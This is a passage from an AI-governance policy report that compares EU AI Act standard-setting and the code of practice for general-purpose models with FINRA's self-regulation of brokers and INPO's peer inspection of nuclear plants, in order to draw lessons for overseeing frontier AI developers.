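Legislators then postponed the duties themselves through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July 2026. In its second recital, the European Union (2026) named the delayed standards as one reason compliance had become more burdensome than expected, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. The rules will now apply to high-risk uses such as hiring, education and law enforcement from 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned. They will apply to safety components in products covered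 by other EU laws from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

Some of Corporate Europe Observatory's interviewees suspected large technology companies of deliberately delaying the work because they preferred to write standards at the international level. This is unproven, and translating a law about rights into engineering requirements would have been slow anyway. But even when private drafters delay a public law unintentionally, the firms it regulates get more time before they must comply. The Commission could have reduced the dependence on private drafters by writing common specifications. It said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

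In October 2026 the Commission proposed a broader reform of European standard-setting. The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* reports that the reform would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four, set clearer deadlines and clarify when the Commission may use common specifications. It would also strengthen the duty to include small firms and civil society. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree to it.

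As of early December 2026, the Official Journal had cited one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers how companies run a quality-management system for the AI they provide. CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert. A company that follows it is presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act (Arthur Cox, *Horizon Scanner*, 2026). JTC 21's other published documents, including a standard on the competence of professional AI ethicists, do not have this legal effect. The draft cybersecurity standard went to public enquiry in May 2026, and iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* lists its planned publication date as January 2027.

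### What counts as an acceptable risk

Article 9 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that develops and sells it, to reduce the system's risks until the remaining risk is "acceptable". The Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable. JTC 21 had to make the requirement usable, and its draft standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to public enquiry in May 2026.

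Under the draft, management adopts a policy for deciding which risks are acceptable, and the provider turns it into criteria. The provider then looks for hazards in the system's intended use and foreseeable misuse, and estimates how likely and severe each harm would be. It compares these estimates with its criteria, applies controls where a risk is too high, and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable overall. It also has to test the system and keep collecting information after the system is on sale.

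This is more precise than Article 9, and it keeps the Act's focus on harm to people. But the draft does not define "acceptable", the word in the law that needed a definition. Its scope clause requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptability and states that the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

Suppose two companies sell software that ranks job applicants, and both products wrongly reject qualified women more often than qualified men. One company might set its limit for the difference at two percentage points and the other at five. Both would have to follow the process and support their choices with evidence, but the scope clause sets no common limit that would rule out the higher figure. The draft's annex on criteria for fundamental rights is "informative", which in a standard means it offers guidance without adding requirements. The draft also includes an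 instruction to consider the state of the art, defined partly as generally accepted good practice. If the whole industry tolerates a certain error rate, a company could cite that to support its own limit.

There are good reasons for this restraint: the standard covers everything from exam marking to power grids, so no single number could suit every use, and a private committee has no mandate to decide how much discrimination society should accept. But the draft leaves that decision to the company selling the product instead of returning it to a legislature or regulator. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired JTC 21, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards tend to focus more on process than outcome, and that this makes an outcome harder to enforce.

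The Commission may still object. Its checklist for assessing standards includes the criteria that the text should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible. It could ask for minimum limits for particular uses, though agreeing on them would take even more time.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The high-risk standards mostly cover particular uses of AI. For general-purpose models, including those of the frontier developers, the EU used a different procedure. The Commission's AI Office organised the drafting of a code of practice and appointed outside experts to chair it, including Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest, and the Commission received 430 written submissions. The first draft appeared in November 2024.

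Developers met the chairs and vice-chairs in dedicated workshops that other stakeholders did not attend, which gave them better access than most other participants and a private opportunity to argue for weaker wording. Corporate Europe Observatory, writing during the drafting, expected the developers to do most of the work and called the process at least as friendly to industry as standard-setting. But the chairs were responsible for the text, and a company could not gain votes by joining several national bodies. The chairs' names were also public, unlike those of the experts in JTC 21.

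This procedure was faster, and the Commission endorsed the code before CEN and CENELEC published their first standard for the Act. However, the code still needed interpretation. One commitment requires developers to assign four responsibilities for managing serious risks: overseeing them, owning them, supporting and monitoring the work, and providing assurance that it is effective. In October 2026 the Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a legal analysis with a detailed checklist for this requirement.

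Signing the code is voluntary, but developers must comply with the Act whether or not they sign. The duties the code covers have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them through the AI Office, including with fines. Signing gives a developer a practical guide to compliance but no legal presumption that it has complied, because only a harmonised standard can provide that. As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked CEN and CENELEC to write one for general-purpose models.

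## FINRA: self-regulation of US brokers under a public regulator

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the possible model for SAFA, writes rules, as CEN and CENELEC do, but also inspects companies and punishes them. It is a private non-profit organisation whose powers rest on the Maloney Act of 1938, which let American brokers' associations regulate their members under the SEC. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when its predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, founded in 1939, merged with the part of the New York Stock Exchange that supervised member firms.

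### Membership, rules and penalties

A firm that trades securities for the public has to register with the SEC and, with few exceptions, join FINRA. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. A firm that FINRA expels therefore loses its brokerage business. Individual brokers must also pass examinations and register.

Member firms elect seven of FINRA's governors: three from small firms, one from a mid-size firm and three from large firms. Public governors, who have no significant ties to the industry, outnumber industry governors. However, the board itself appoints the public governors, so no government official or investors' group helps choose them.

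FINRA drafts its rules with advice from committees that include member firms. After FINRA's board approves a rule, the SEC publishes it for comment and decides whether to accept it. The SEC can change an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative. FINRA must also file fee changes with the SEC. Congress's auditors check how well the SEC oversees FINRA.

FINRA's examiners can demand a firm's records and question its staff, and a broker who refuses to answer can lose the right to work in the industry. Most disciplinary cases end in a settlement. Otherwise a hearing officer on FINRA's staff decides the case, usually with two panellists from the industry. The firm or broker can appeal to FINRA's National Adjudicatory Council, which has industry and non-industry members, then to the SEC and finally to a federal appeals court.

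This takes a large organisation. The figures below are from FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026).

| Measure | 2025 |
|---|---|
| Member firms | About 3,200 |
| Registered individuals | About 630,000 |
| Employees at the end of the year | About 3,700, down from 4,200 |
| Operating revenue | $1.66 billion, after $150 million in rebates to members |
| Expenses | $1.72 billion |
| Routine examinations of firms, chosen by risk | 970 |
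| Examinations or investigations prompted by a specific concern | More than 6,500, including unfinished ones |
| Cases referred to the SEC, other regulators or law enforcement | 1,729 |
| Fines | $77.6 million |
| Compensation ordered for investors | $17.1 million |
| Individuals barred / suspended | 187 / 235 |
| Firms expelled / suspended | 1 / 4 |

The number of routine examinations each year is about 30% of the number of member firms, so an average firm might expect one roughly every three years, and a risky firm more often. Fines equal less than 5% of expenses. FINRA's *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* gives a slightly lower total for fines of $74.2 million. FINRA leaves fines out of its operating budget and ignores them when it sets staff pay, which removes one financial motive for punishing firms.

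FINRA's finances also give it some protection from its members. It aims to hold at least a year's spending in reserve, and at the end of 2025 it had $2.3 billion, built up mainly from the sale of its stake in the Nasdaq stock market. Members who disliked an investigation could not quickly cut off its funding. But the board that approved $150 million in rebates to members includes representatives of the firms that received them. FINRA reports that its fees, as a share of members' revenues, were the lowest in 15 years.

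### Evidence on misconduct

The most thorough study of the people FINRA oversees is *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru. They used BrokerCheck, FINRA's public database, to collect the records of everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States between 2005 and 2015, about 1.2 million people. They counted an adviser as having a record of misconduct if, for example, a customer's complaint had led to a payment, a regulator had sanctioned the adviser, or an employer had dismissed the adviser after an allegation.

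Seven percent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. About a third of those with a record were repeat offenders. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44% of those who lost their jobs found another in the industry within a year, typically at a firm with a worse record than the one they had left.

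Some firms settle weak complaints to avoid the cost of a dispute, so the seven percent figure is not a rate of proven fraud. Egan and colleagues also had no comparison group of similar brokers under a purely public regulator. The nearest evidence comes from investment advisers, whom FINRA does not regulate. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar found in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?* (2019) that when the United States moved mid-sized advisory firms from the SEC to state regulators, complaints against them rose by 30 to 40% of the usual rate relative to firms that stayed with the SEC. The choice of regulator evidently matters, but both regulators in that study were public, so it did not test self-regulation.

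BrokerCheck is also incomplete. A broker can ask arbitrators to remove a customer's complaint through expungement, which FINRA has long described as an extraordinary remedy. A 2013 study by the Public Investors Arbitration Bar Association, whose members are lawyers for investors, found that arbitrators granted 89% of requests in settled cases between January 2007 and mid-May 2009, and 97% from then until the end of 2011. A customer who has accepted a settlement has little reason to oppose the request, so the arbitrators often heard only the broker's side.

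Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob studied 6,660 expungement requests in *Deleting Misconduct* (2021). Brokers with a previously expunged complaint were 3.3 times as likely as the average broker to engage in new misconduct, which suggests that not all of the deleted complaints were baseless. Egan and colleagues relied on BrokerCheck, so they probably missed some misconduct because the complaints had been deleted.

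FINRA later tightened the procedure. Since October 2023, a broker who makes a separate request for expungement has needed unanimous approval from a panel of three randomly selected, specially qualified arbitrators. Requests also have time limits, and state regulators can take part in the hearings.

FINRA took longer to deal with repeat offenders. In 2015 two FINRA economists, Hammad Qureshi and Jonathan Sokobin, showed that the 20% of brokers who looked riskiest beforehand accounted for more than 55% of the cases of harm to investors. FINRA did not gain the power to require firms with far more misconduct than their peers to set aside money in a restricted account until January 2022.

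FINRA's disciplinary cases fell from 552 in 2024 to 431 in 2025, after a decade of decline, according to a count by the law firm Eversheds Sutherland reported in InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). Brokers may be behaving better, or FINRA may be looking less hard, and it is impossible to tell which from the number of cases. FINRA's accounts show that its income from fines rose in the same year.

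### Why a members' body inspects too little

In *Self-Regulation and Government Oversight* (2005), Peter DeMarzo, Michael Fishman and Kathleen Hagerty explained why a body that serves its members would choose to inspect them less than their customers want. In their model, an agent such as a broker manages a customer's money. Only the agent sees how well the investment did, so the agent can report a worse result than the true one and keep the difference. A self-regulatory body decides how often to investigate and how heavily to punish, and it sets both to make its members as well off as possible. The agents then compete for customers through the contracts they offer.

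Inspection protects customers against cheating, and so does paying agents so well that they would not risk losing the income. With less inspection, customers have to pay more.

As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose a broker who earns a fee R can secretly keep $1,000 of a client's profit, but loses both that money and the fee if caught, which happens with probability p. An honest broker earns R, while a dishonest one can expect (1 − p) × (R + $1,000). Honesty is therefore at least as profitable only if R is at least $1,000 × (1 − p)/p, which is $250 if p is 0.8 and $1,000 if p is 0.5.

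When p is 0.5, a rival broker cannot win the client by charging $400, because the client would realise that the rival could expect $700 from cheating at that fee and so would probably cheat. Weak inspection therefore protects every member's fee from competition without any agreement on prices. Customers lose even if nobody steals from them, because they pay more for honest service.

DeMarzo and colleagues then added to their model a government that can run its own investigations. The self-regulatory body responds by inspecting more, but only enough to keep the government from stepping in. A public regulator can therefore have a large effect while bringing few cases itself. This effect depends on a credible threat of intervention, so if the regulator loses staff or political support, the self-regulatory body can inspect less without causing it to step in.

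The model's assumption that the body cares only about its members is too pessimistic for an organisation with professional investigators and a public majority on its board. Its assumptions about customers are too optimistic, since many cannot tell when a contract gives a broker a reason to cheat. Egan and colleagues found that misconduct was concentrated at firms with retail customers, and in counties with lower education levels and more elderly residents. Weak inspection may expose these customers to theft as well as higher fees.

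FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was responsible for policing Nasdaq dealers, who had considerable influence within it. William Christie and Paul Schultz reported in *Why Do NASDAQ Market Makers Avoid Odd-Eighth Quotes?* (1994) that dealers almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. In 1996 the SEC censured the association for failing to police the dealers, and the association promised to spend an additional $100 million over five years on supervision and enforcement.

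### What a fine can achieve when members can leave

Even a body that wants to enforce its rules needs penalties large enough to deter violations. In another invented example, an AI developer can save $50 million by skipping a safety test, and its industry body has a 20% chance of detecting this. A developer that thinks only about money will compare the saving with the expected fine, which is the chance of detection multiplied by the size of the fine. To deter it, the fine must be at least $50 million ÷ 0.2, or $250 million.

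Now suppose the developer can resign, at a cost of only $100 million in lost business and reputation. It would resign rather than pay a larger fine, so the body cannot collect one. At a detection probability of 0.2, the expected fine is only $20 million, and the developer skips the test. To deter it with a $100 million fine, the body would have to raise the detection probability to 0.5.

Compulsory membership changes the cost of leaving. If the law allowed only members to sell frontier models, resignation might cost the developer $2 billion.

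| Membership | Cost of leaving | Largest fine the body can collect | Lowest detection probability that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | $100 million | $100 million | 0.5 |
| Compulsory | $2 billion | $2 billion | 0.025 with the largest fine, 0.2 with a fine of $250 million |

The body could now collect the $250 million fine without improving its detection. Relying on huge fines and very rare detection would be unwise, because managers may ignore a remote risk and a court may find the fine excessive. But compulsory membership lets the body choose between heavier fines and closer inspection.

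FINRA relies unusually heavily on this mechanism to collect its own fines, because a federal appeals court in New York held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that it cannot sue to collect them. Brokers have to pay if they want to stay in the industry, but those who leave for good may never pay.

Compulsory membership gives a self-regulatory body no added incentive to inspect its members. It also prevents customers who think the body's inspections are too weak from switching to a firm outside it. It is therefore more important to have a regulator that is willing to intervene when membership is compulsory.

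### Constitutional limits on private enforcement

American courts also limit the compulsory power of private bodies through the private nondelegation doctrine. As Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains, Congress may not give government authority to a private organisation unless an accountable agency keeps the final power to approve, reject or change its actions. The doctrine affects FINRA because federal law requires nearly every broker to submit to FINRA's authority.

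Alpine Securities, a brokerage in Salt Lake City, has used the doctrine to fight its expulsion. In March 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money, traded without authorisation and charged unfair prices. The panel ordered Alpine to stop and expelled it. Alpine's appeal within FINRA put the expulsion on hold, and Alpine sued in October. In April 2023 FINRA began a faster proceeding to expel the firm, alleging that Alpine had broken the order more than 35,000 times and taken over $4 million in unreasonable fees and commissions, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

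The federal appeals court in Washington blocked FINRA's faster expulsion of Alpine in November 2024. FINRA had to wait until the SEC had fully reviewed the case or Alpine's time to ask for a review had run out, according to Stradley Ronon's *D.C. Circuit Ruling*. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because the firm would have to close its securities business, which a later victory at the SEC could not undo. The ruling was preliminary and did not change FINRA's other powers. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025).

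FINRA then changed its rules so that the SEC reviews such an expulsion before it takes effect. Carlton Fields' *FINRA Raises Curtain on Limits to Membership Expulsion and Denial* (2026) notes that the change appears to protect firms but not individual brokers. In the original disciplinary case, FINRA's appeals council had upheld Alpine's expulsion in March 2025 but suspended it until the SEC could review it. The council also cut the compensation owed to customers from $2.3 million to $802,678, according to Shumaker's *FINRA Issues Administrative Order and Decision Regarding Alpine Sanctions*.

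In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed Alpine's constitutional lawsuit. She ruled that FINRA is a private body subordinate to the SEC, which can review FINRA's disciplinary decisions and rewrite its rules. Her court had no jurisdiction over Alpine's remaining claim that firms facing FINRA penalties are entitled to a jury trial. Bloomberg Law's *Finra Gets Brokers' Challenge to Enforcement Power Tossed* (2026) reports that Alpine would have to take that claim directly to an appeals court.

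Alpine's lawyers said they would appeal, according to Financial Planning's *Alpine to appeal latest defeat in challenge of FINRA's constitutionality*. The article quotes Dochtor Kennedy, a lawyer for brokers in other cases, who calls the SEC's review "symbolic at best" because it relies on the record from FINRA's own proceedings. Kennedy's clients would benefit from a weaker FINRA, but a reviewer does depend on the evidence it receives. Public review can also be slow. FINRA filed its first complaint against Alpine in 2019, and the firm's customers remained exposed to the conduct FINRA was trying to stop.

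A horse-racing case poses a greater threat to private enforcement. In 2020 Congress authorized the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas and neighbouring states, held in 2022 that the law was unconstitutional because the FTC could not reject the authority's policy choices. Congress then amended the law to let the FTC change any of the authority's rules, using wording from the law that governs FINRA.

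On 11 June 2026 the Fifth Circuit accepted the revised rulemaking arrangement but struck down the authority's enforcement powers. Duncan (2026), in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black*, wrote for the court that the authority could investigate, issue subpoenas, conduct searches, impose fines and go to court without the FTC's permission. The FTC could reverse a penalty later, but by then the authority would have done most of the enforcement. If the accused settled, the FTC might never review the case. Duncan compared this to a city that lets private car enthusiasts stop and ticket speeding drivers, with the police reviewing the fines afterwards.

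The Sixth Circuit, which includes Kentucky and Ohio, had upheld the horse-racing law in December 2025. Judges who accept the enforcement powers argue that the FTC can review penalties and write rules governing how the authority enforces the law. In May 2026, Oklahoma and others asked the Supreme Court to take up the Sixth Circuit case, as the Court's docket for *Oklahoma v. United States* (2026) shows, and the authority prepared its response in August. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, written after the June ruling, reported that the law remained in effect, although an injunction blocked its enforcement in Louisiana.

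FINRA is in a stronger position than the horse-racing authority, because the SEC can investigate brokers itself and relieve FINRA of its enforcement duties. But like that authority, FINRA investigates and charges firms before its federal regulator sees a case. If the Supreme Court adopted the Fifth Circuit's reasoning, brokers would almost certainly use it against FINRA.

The disagreement also matters for proposals to regulate AI auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an auditor's accreditation and would need government approval for its standards. Government approval would probably satisfy both courts if the agency could also change the standards. Revoking accreditation would be legally riskier if the law required auditors to have it, since an auditor could lose its business before an agency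 had reviewed the decision. A purely voluntary body would mostly avoid these constitutional problems, but its members could resign when it tried to fine them.

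## Nuclear power: inspection by peers after Three Mile Island

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) inspects nuclear plants in the United States, rates each one in confidence and presents the result to the company's chief executive. It cannot fine its members, and no law names it as a body that nuclear operators must join. Yet every company licensed to run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it continuously, according to INPO's chapter of the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in 2026 by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors.

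### Why the utilities founded INPO

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water through a valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. A similar valve had stuck open in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. The operators there recognised the problem in time, but the lessons from that incident were never passed on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

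The accident also hurt other utilities. The NRC had reactors of the same make shut down for changes, stopped granting new operating licences until the following year, and then required costly improvements at every plant. A presidential commission urged the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence", according to *NRC’s Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. The utilities founded INPO before the end of 1979.

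Joseph Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, drew on well over a hundred interviews to describe what followed Three Mile Island. Some writers now apply the phrase in his title to AI companies. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the idea in economic terms: an industry's reputation is a public good, so a careless firm can benefit from the trust that careful firms have earned. The careful firms therefore have a reason to police it.

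A shared reputation can also give companies a reason to hide damaging information. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, such information about both companies began to emerge. Trout reports that other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, and they did.

### A plant evaluation, step by step

INPO has about 375 staff, some on loan from utilities, and a budget of about $110 million, over 35 times the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 revenue. Its members, the companies it inspects, control both its funding and its board. Their dues provide most of the money, and the board consists of INPO's chief executive and the chief executives of member companies. A council of outsiders only advises.

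Each plant receives a visit about every two years, with full reviews alternating with smaller ones. A full review works roughly like this:

1. Analysts study the plant's data, and observers may visit during a busy period such as refuelling.
2. A team of about 18 to 25 specialists arrives, including people who do the same jobs at other utilities. INPO expected to borrow about 650 such peers for short assignments in 2025.
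3. The team watches people work and puts control-room crews through simulated emergencies. It compares what it sees with INPO's "performance objectives and criteria", which cover 15 areas, from maintenance to leadership, and often go beyond what the NRC requires.
4. INPO gives the plant an overall rating from 1 (best) to 5 (worst).
5. The team presents its findings to the utility's chief executive at an exit meeting. It often adds subjective comments about problems that have not yet affected performance.
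6. The utility corrects the weaknesses, and INPO checks that it has done so. Weak plants get closer monitoring and more visits. If a company does not respond, INPO can go to its board of directors and eventually suspend its membership.

INPO keeps the rating secret from the public, but has traditionally used an annual conference to show the heads of all the utilities how their plants compare. Chief executives of poorly performing utilities have to face peers whose opinions matter to them and whose business they are endangering.

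The evaluation report also goes to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the utilities own. NEIL covers damage to a plant and part of the cost of replacing its electricity. According to Trout, a utility must belong to INPO to buy a NEIL policy, and INPO's findings affect the premium. Federal rules require reactor owners to insure against the cost of cleaning up after an accident, so a company that INPO suspended could lose its coverage and soon face action by the NRC. Membership is legally voluntary, but leaving would be very expensive.

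NEIL is a mutual insurer, so one utility's accident costs the others money. This gives them a financial reason to want strict inspections, in addition to their concern about public opinion.

### Circulating lessons from other plants

INPO also set up a system so that warnings would not be lost, as the one from Davis-Besse had been. An NRC review in the early 1980s noted that American plants alone produced several thousand event reports a year, too many for one utility to screen. INPO's analysts read them centrally, pick out events that could happen elsewhere and send warnings to all members. In February 1990, for example, they warned about a type of relief valve that could open too early and release too much.

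INPO now issues its warnings at four levels. The top two set standards that plants must meet, and evaluation teams can check whether a plant has acted on them. Without that check, a utility could receive a warning and do nothing. In March 1986, operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania mishandled control rods, which regulate the reactor's power. Similar errors had already occurred at other plants, but the company had not trained its operators on those errors.

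### What the regulator sees

The NRC makes the binding rules, carries out its own inspections, and can fine an operator, shut its plant or revoke its licence. Under an agreement with INPO, NRC staff can observe some INPO evaluations if the utility consents. When INPO finds a problem that the utility is legally required to report, it tells the utility first, and makes sure the NRC is informed if the utility doesn't report it.

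The NRC also has limited access to the evaluation reports. Under rules that GAO described in 1991, the agency's inspectors at each plant had to read INPO's reports and check that the utility had disclosed any significant safety problem. They could not take the reports away or base regulatory action on them. These restrictions protected INPO's confidentiality and meant the NRC had to find its own evidence before punishing anyone.

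GAO found no sign that the NRC was relying on INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, though the NRC had done so to some extent earlier. In 1981 NRC teams carried out ten special inspections of plant management, and the agency then cut the number to between three and six a year because INPO was doing similar work.

### Peach Bottom

In January 1988, INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to directors of the Philadelphia Electric Company describing the trouble at its Peach Bottom plant. John Austin (1988), one of the two executives Pate mainly criticised, forwarded the letter to the NRC.

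INPO had found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive and chief operating officer. It brought the next evaluation forward to December 1985 and gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. The executives were defensive, so Pate wrote to them, sent a team to check on progress and met them privately. In October 1986 the rating improved to 4. The NRC was also worried. It had described sloppy work and complacency in its assessment that June, and in November its chairman privately warned the chief executive.

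Late in 1986 the company assigned six engineers from General Electric to the shifts to make the operators more professional. The engineers reported what they saw to management, without result, and then went to the NRC. On 31 March 1987 the agency ordered the plant to shut down because operators had been sleeping on duty. In interviews that the company collected afterwards, witnesses described video games and rubber-band fights in the control room, and one occasion when everybody there was asleep.

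INPO had identified weak supervision more than two years before the shutdown, but its private pressure did not change the company. Pate admitted that conditions had been worse than INPO knew. The NRC had also relied on persuasion until the engineers gave it evidence it could act on.

The plant did not improve immediately after the shutdown. INPO gave it another 5 in September 1987, and at the exit meeting the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him about problems when the company had just reorganised. In December the company refused to let INPO see the interviews, then relented after Pate insisted. In his letter, Pate argued that the company was making scapegoats of the operators while nobody at headquarters had been held accountable for the failure. He asked the company to give copies to NEIL, the plant's co-owners and the NRC's leaders.

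Trout, citing Rees, writes that INPO got both top executives dismissed by leaking damaging information to the NRC. The letter suggests that INPO acted more openly, since Pate asked the company itself to hand the information over. Either way, INPO's influence over the executives depended on others who could hurt the company: a regulator that was keeping the plant shut, an insurer, and co-owners who were losing money.

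### Fewer shutdowns, many causes

The average American reactor shut down automatically about seven times in 1980, but less than once a year by the mid-1990s. According to federal energy statistics, reactors produced about 56% of their potential output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. INPO reports that radiation doses to workers and industrial accident rates are now near record lows. Automatic shutdowns rose again in late 2023 and early 2024, after two record years, and INPO is struggling to meet its target of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

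INPO cannot be credited with all of these gains. Every operator joined at about the same time, so there are no similar plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules and inspections in the same years. Shutdowns fell sharply during INPO's first decade, but most of the rise in output came in the 1990s, when electricity markets began to reward plants for running more, owners started to consolidate, and some weak plants closed.

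The industry gives INPO only part of the credit. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), from NEI, the industry's main trade body, lists INPO alongside the utilities' safety culture, a strong NRC and the agency's focus on the largest risks. In the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), INPO's own representative says the utilities' teams deserve most of the credit.

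### Davis-Besse in 2002

A low number of shutdowns can also hide a serious danger. In March 2002, workers at Davis-Besse found that boric acid in leaking cooling water had eaten a roughly football-sized cavity through more than six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid. Only a stainless-steel lining less than half an inch thick still held back the high-pressure water. The plant had been generating electricity while the acid corroded the lid.

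The corrosion had gone on for years, during which INPO's teams had visited the plant. The industry had known about the dangers of boric acid since the 1980s. The NRC did no better. In late 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection, but the agency let it run until February. The NRC's inspector general later concluded that the agency had decided this largely to spare the owner expense. A public regulator that backs up a private body adds little protection if it misses the same warning signs or yields to the same commercial pressure.

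Davis-Besse had also shown, in the 1980s, that inspections focused on management can miss weaknesses in equipment. An NRC team carried out such an inspection at the plant in 1984 but failed to see that its backup cooling equipment was vulnerable to the extensive failures that soon followed. GAO reports that the NRC then replaced these visits with detailed examinations of particular safety systems. INPO similarly added specialist visits after 2002 to look for leaks.

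### The argument over secrecy

INPO keeps its warnings to members confidential, as it does its ratings. GAO found about 12 cases in two years in which the NRC decided not to issue a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry. These cases were few compared with the roughly 90 notices the NRC issued each year, but in them the public did not learn that a fault at one plant might affect others. GAO recommended that the NRC publish its notices even when INPO had already warned the industry. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a campaign group, sued to obtain INPO's event reports, but a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the NRC could withhold them.

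INPO's officials told GAO that publishing INPO's reports would make utilities and their staff less candid. They expected a company under public criticism to become defensive and do only what the rules required. They also feared that publication would turn INPO into a regulator, and thought it counterproductive to publish lists of shortcomings measured against a standard of excellence.

Peach Bottom counts against the argument for secrecy, because its managers were defensive even in private. One bad case does not prove that secrecy fails, and many other evaluations may have worked as INPO hopes. But outsiders cannot check whether INPO spots dangerous plants, because its ratings are secret. The case for secrecy is weaker for general warnings than for ratings. Utilities already have to report events to the NRC, which publishes the reports, and in aviation NASA publishes many anonymised reports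 without putting pilots off filing them.

### Do AI developers share a common fate?

Researchers on AI governance often draw lessons from nuclear power. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) calls nuclear power the most direct parallel to frontier AI among the industries it examines, because both could cause a catastrophe. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that writers on domestic safety regulation are quite optimistic that AI can build on proven methods. But AI companies may not have the same reasons to cooperate as nuclear companies, even if the dangers are similar.

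Trout thinks an "AI Three Mile Island" would damage every developer's reputation. The evidence since the Hugging Face break-in is mixed. California sued only OpenAI, but Australia plans a law that would apply to every frontier developer operating there. Developers probably do take some of the blame for one another's accidents, but perhaps not enough to outweigh what they gain by moving fast.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one of four AI developers can save $80 million by skipping a precaution, but that this adds one percentage point to the risk of an accident that would cost each of the four $5 billion. The developer skips the precaution because its own expected loss is only $50 million. The expected loss to all four is $200 million, so the other three have good reason to stop it. A mutual insurer could do so by raising the developer's premium by $50 million, which would bring the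 cost of skipping the precaution to $100 million, more than the developer would save.

Suppose skipping the precaution also lets the developer launch early and win $500 million of business from its rivals. Its gain is then $580 million, so it would still skip the precaution even if it had to bear the whole $200 million expected loss.

Utilities in 1979 had almost no such temptation. Each had its own territory, state commissions set its prices, and it could usually recover reasonable safety costs from its customers. A utility could explain a mistake to a neighbouring utility without losing customers to it. Some utilities now compete to sell electricity, and INPO says they still share safety information. But a better way to maintain a pump does not make one company's electricity more attractive than another's, whereas an AI laboratory that explains how it tests a new model may reveal how it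 built the model. The peers who inspected an AI laboratory would also come from its direct competitors.

Trout expects competition to reduce ordinary faults, because customers avoid unreliable products, but he expects developers to keep neglecting rare catastrophes. He proposes compulsory insurance against catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual insurer that all the leading developers own. He works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the idea, but he also reports evidence that complicates it. Since 1975 American reactor operators have had to help pay for a major accident at any plant, yet they did not create INPO until after the accident at Three Mile Island. Their liability insurance had not prevented that accident.

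The losses also fall on different parties. NEIL pays for damage to the utility's own plant, which the owner badly wants to avoid. When AI agents break into another company's computers, outsiders suffer most of the harm, and the developer pays only if a law or a court makes it. Its insurer might then save more money by helping it avoid liability than by preventing accidents. Trout favours clear, strict liability for this reason.

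Reactors also change slowly, so INPO can refine its criteria over decades. If laboratories keep releasing a model about every two months, a dozen could appear between INPO-style visits. But much of INPO's inspection concerns the organisation, including whether supervisors enforce the rules, staff learn from accidents elsewhere, and bad news reaches the chief executive. These habits change more slowly than models. A visiting team could judge them at an AI laboratory by tracing a few recent safety warnings from the engineer who raised them to the manager who decided what to do. Someone would still have to test each model, and only a regulator with powers like the NRC's could stop a laboratory that ignored the result.

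## Safety programmes run by trade associations: chemicals and offshore oil

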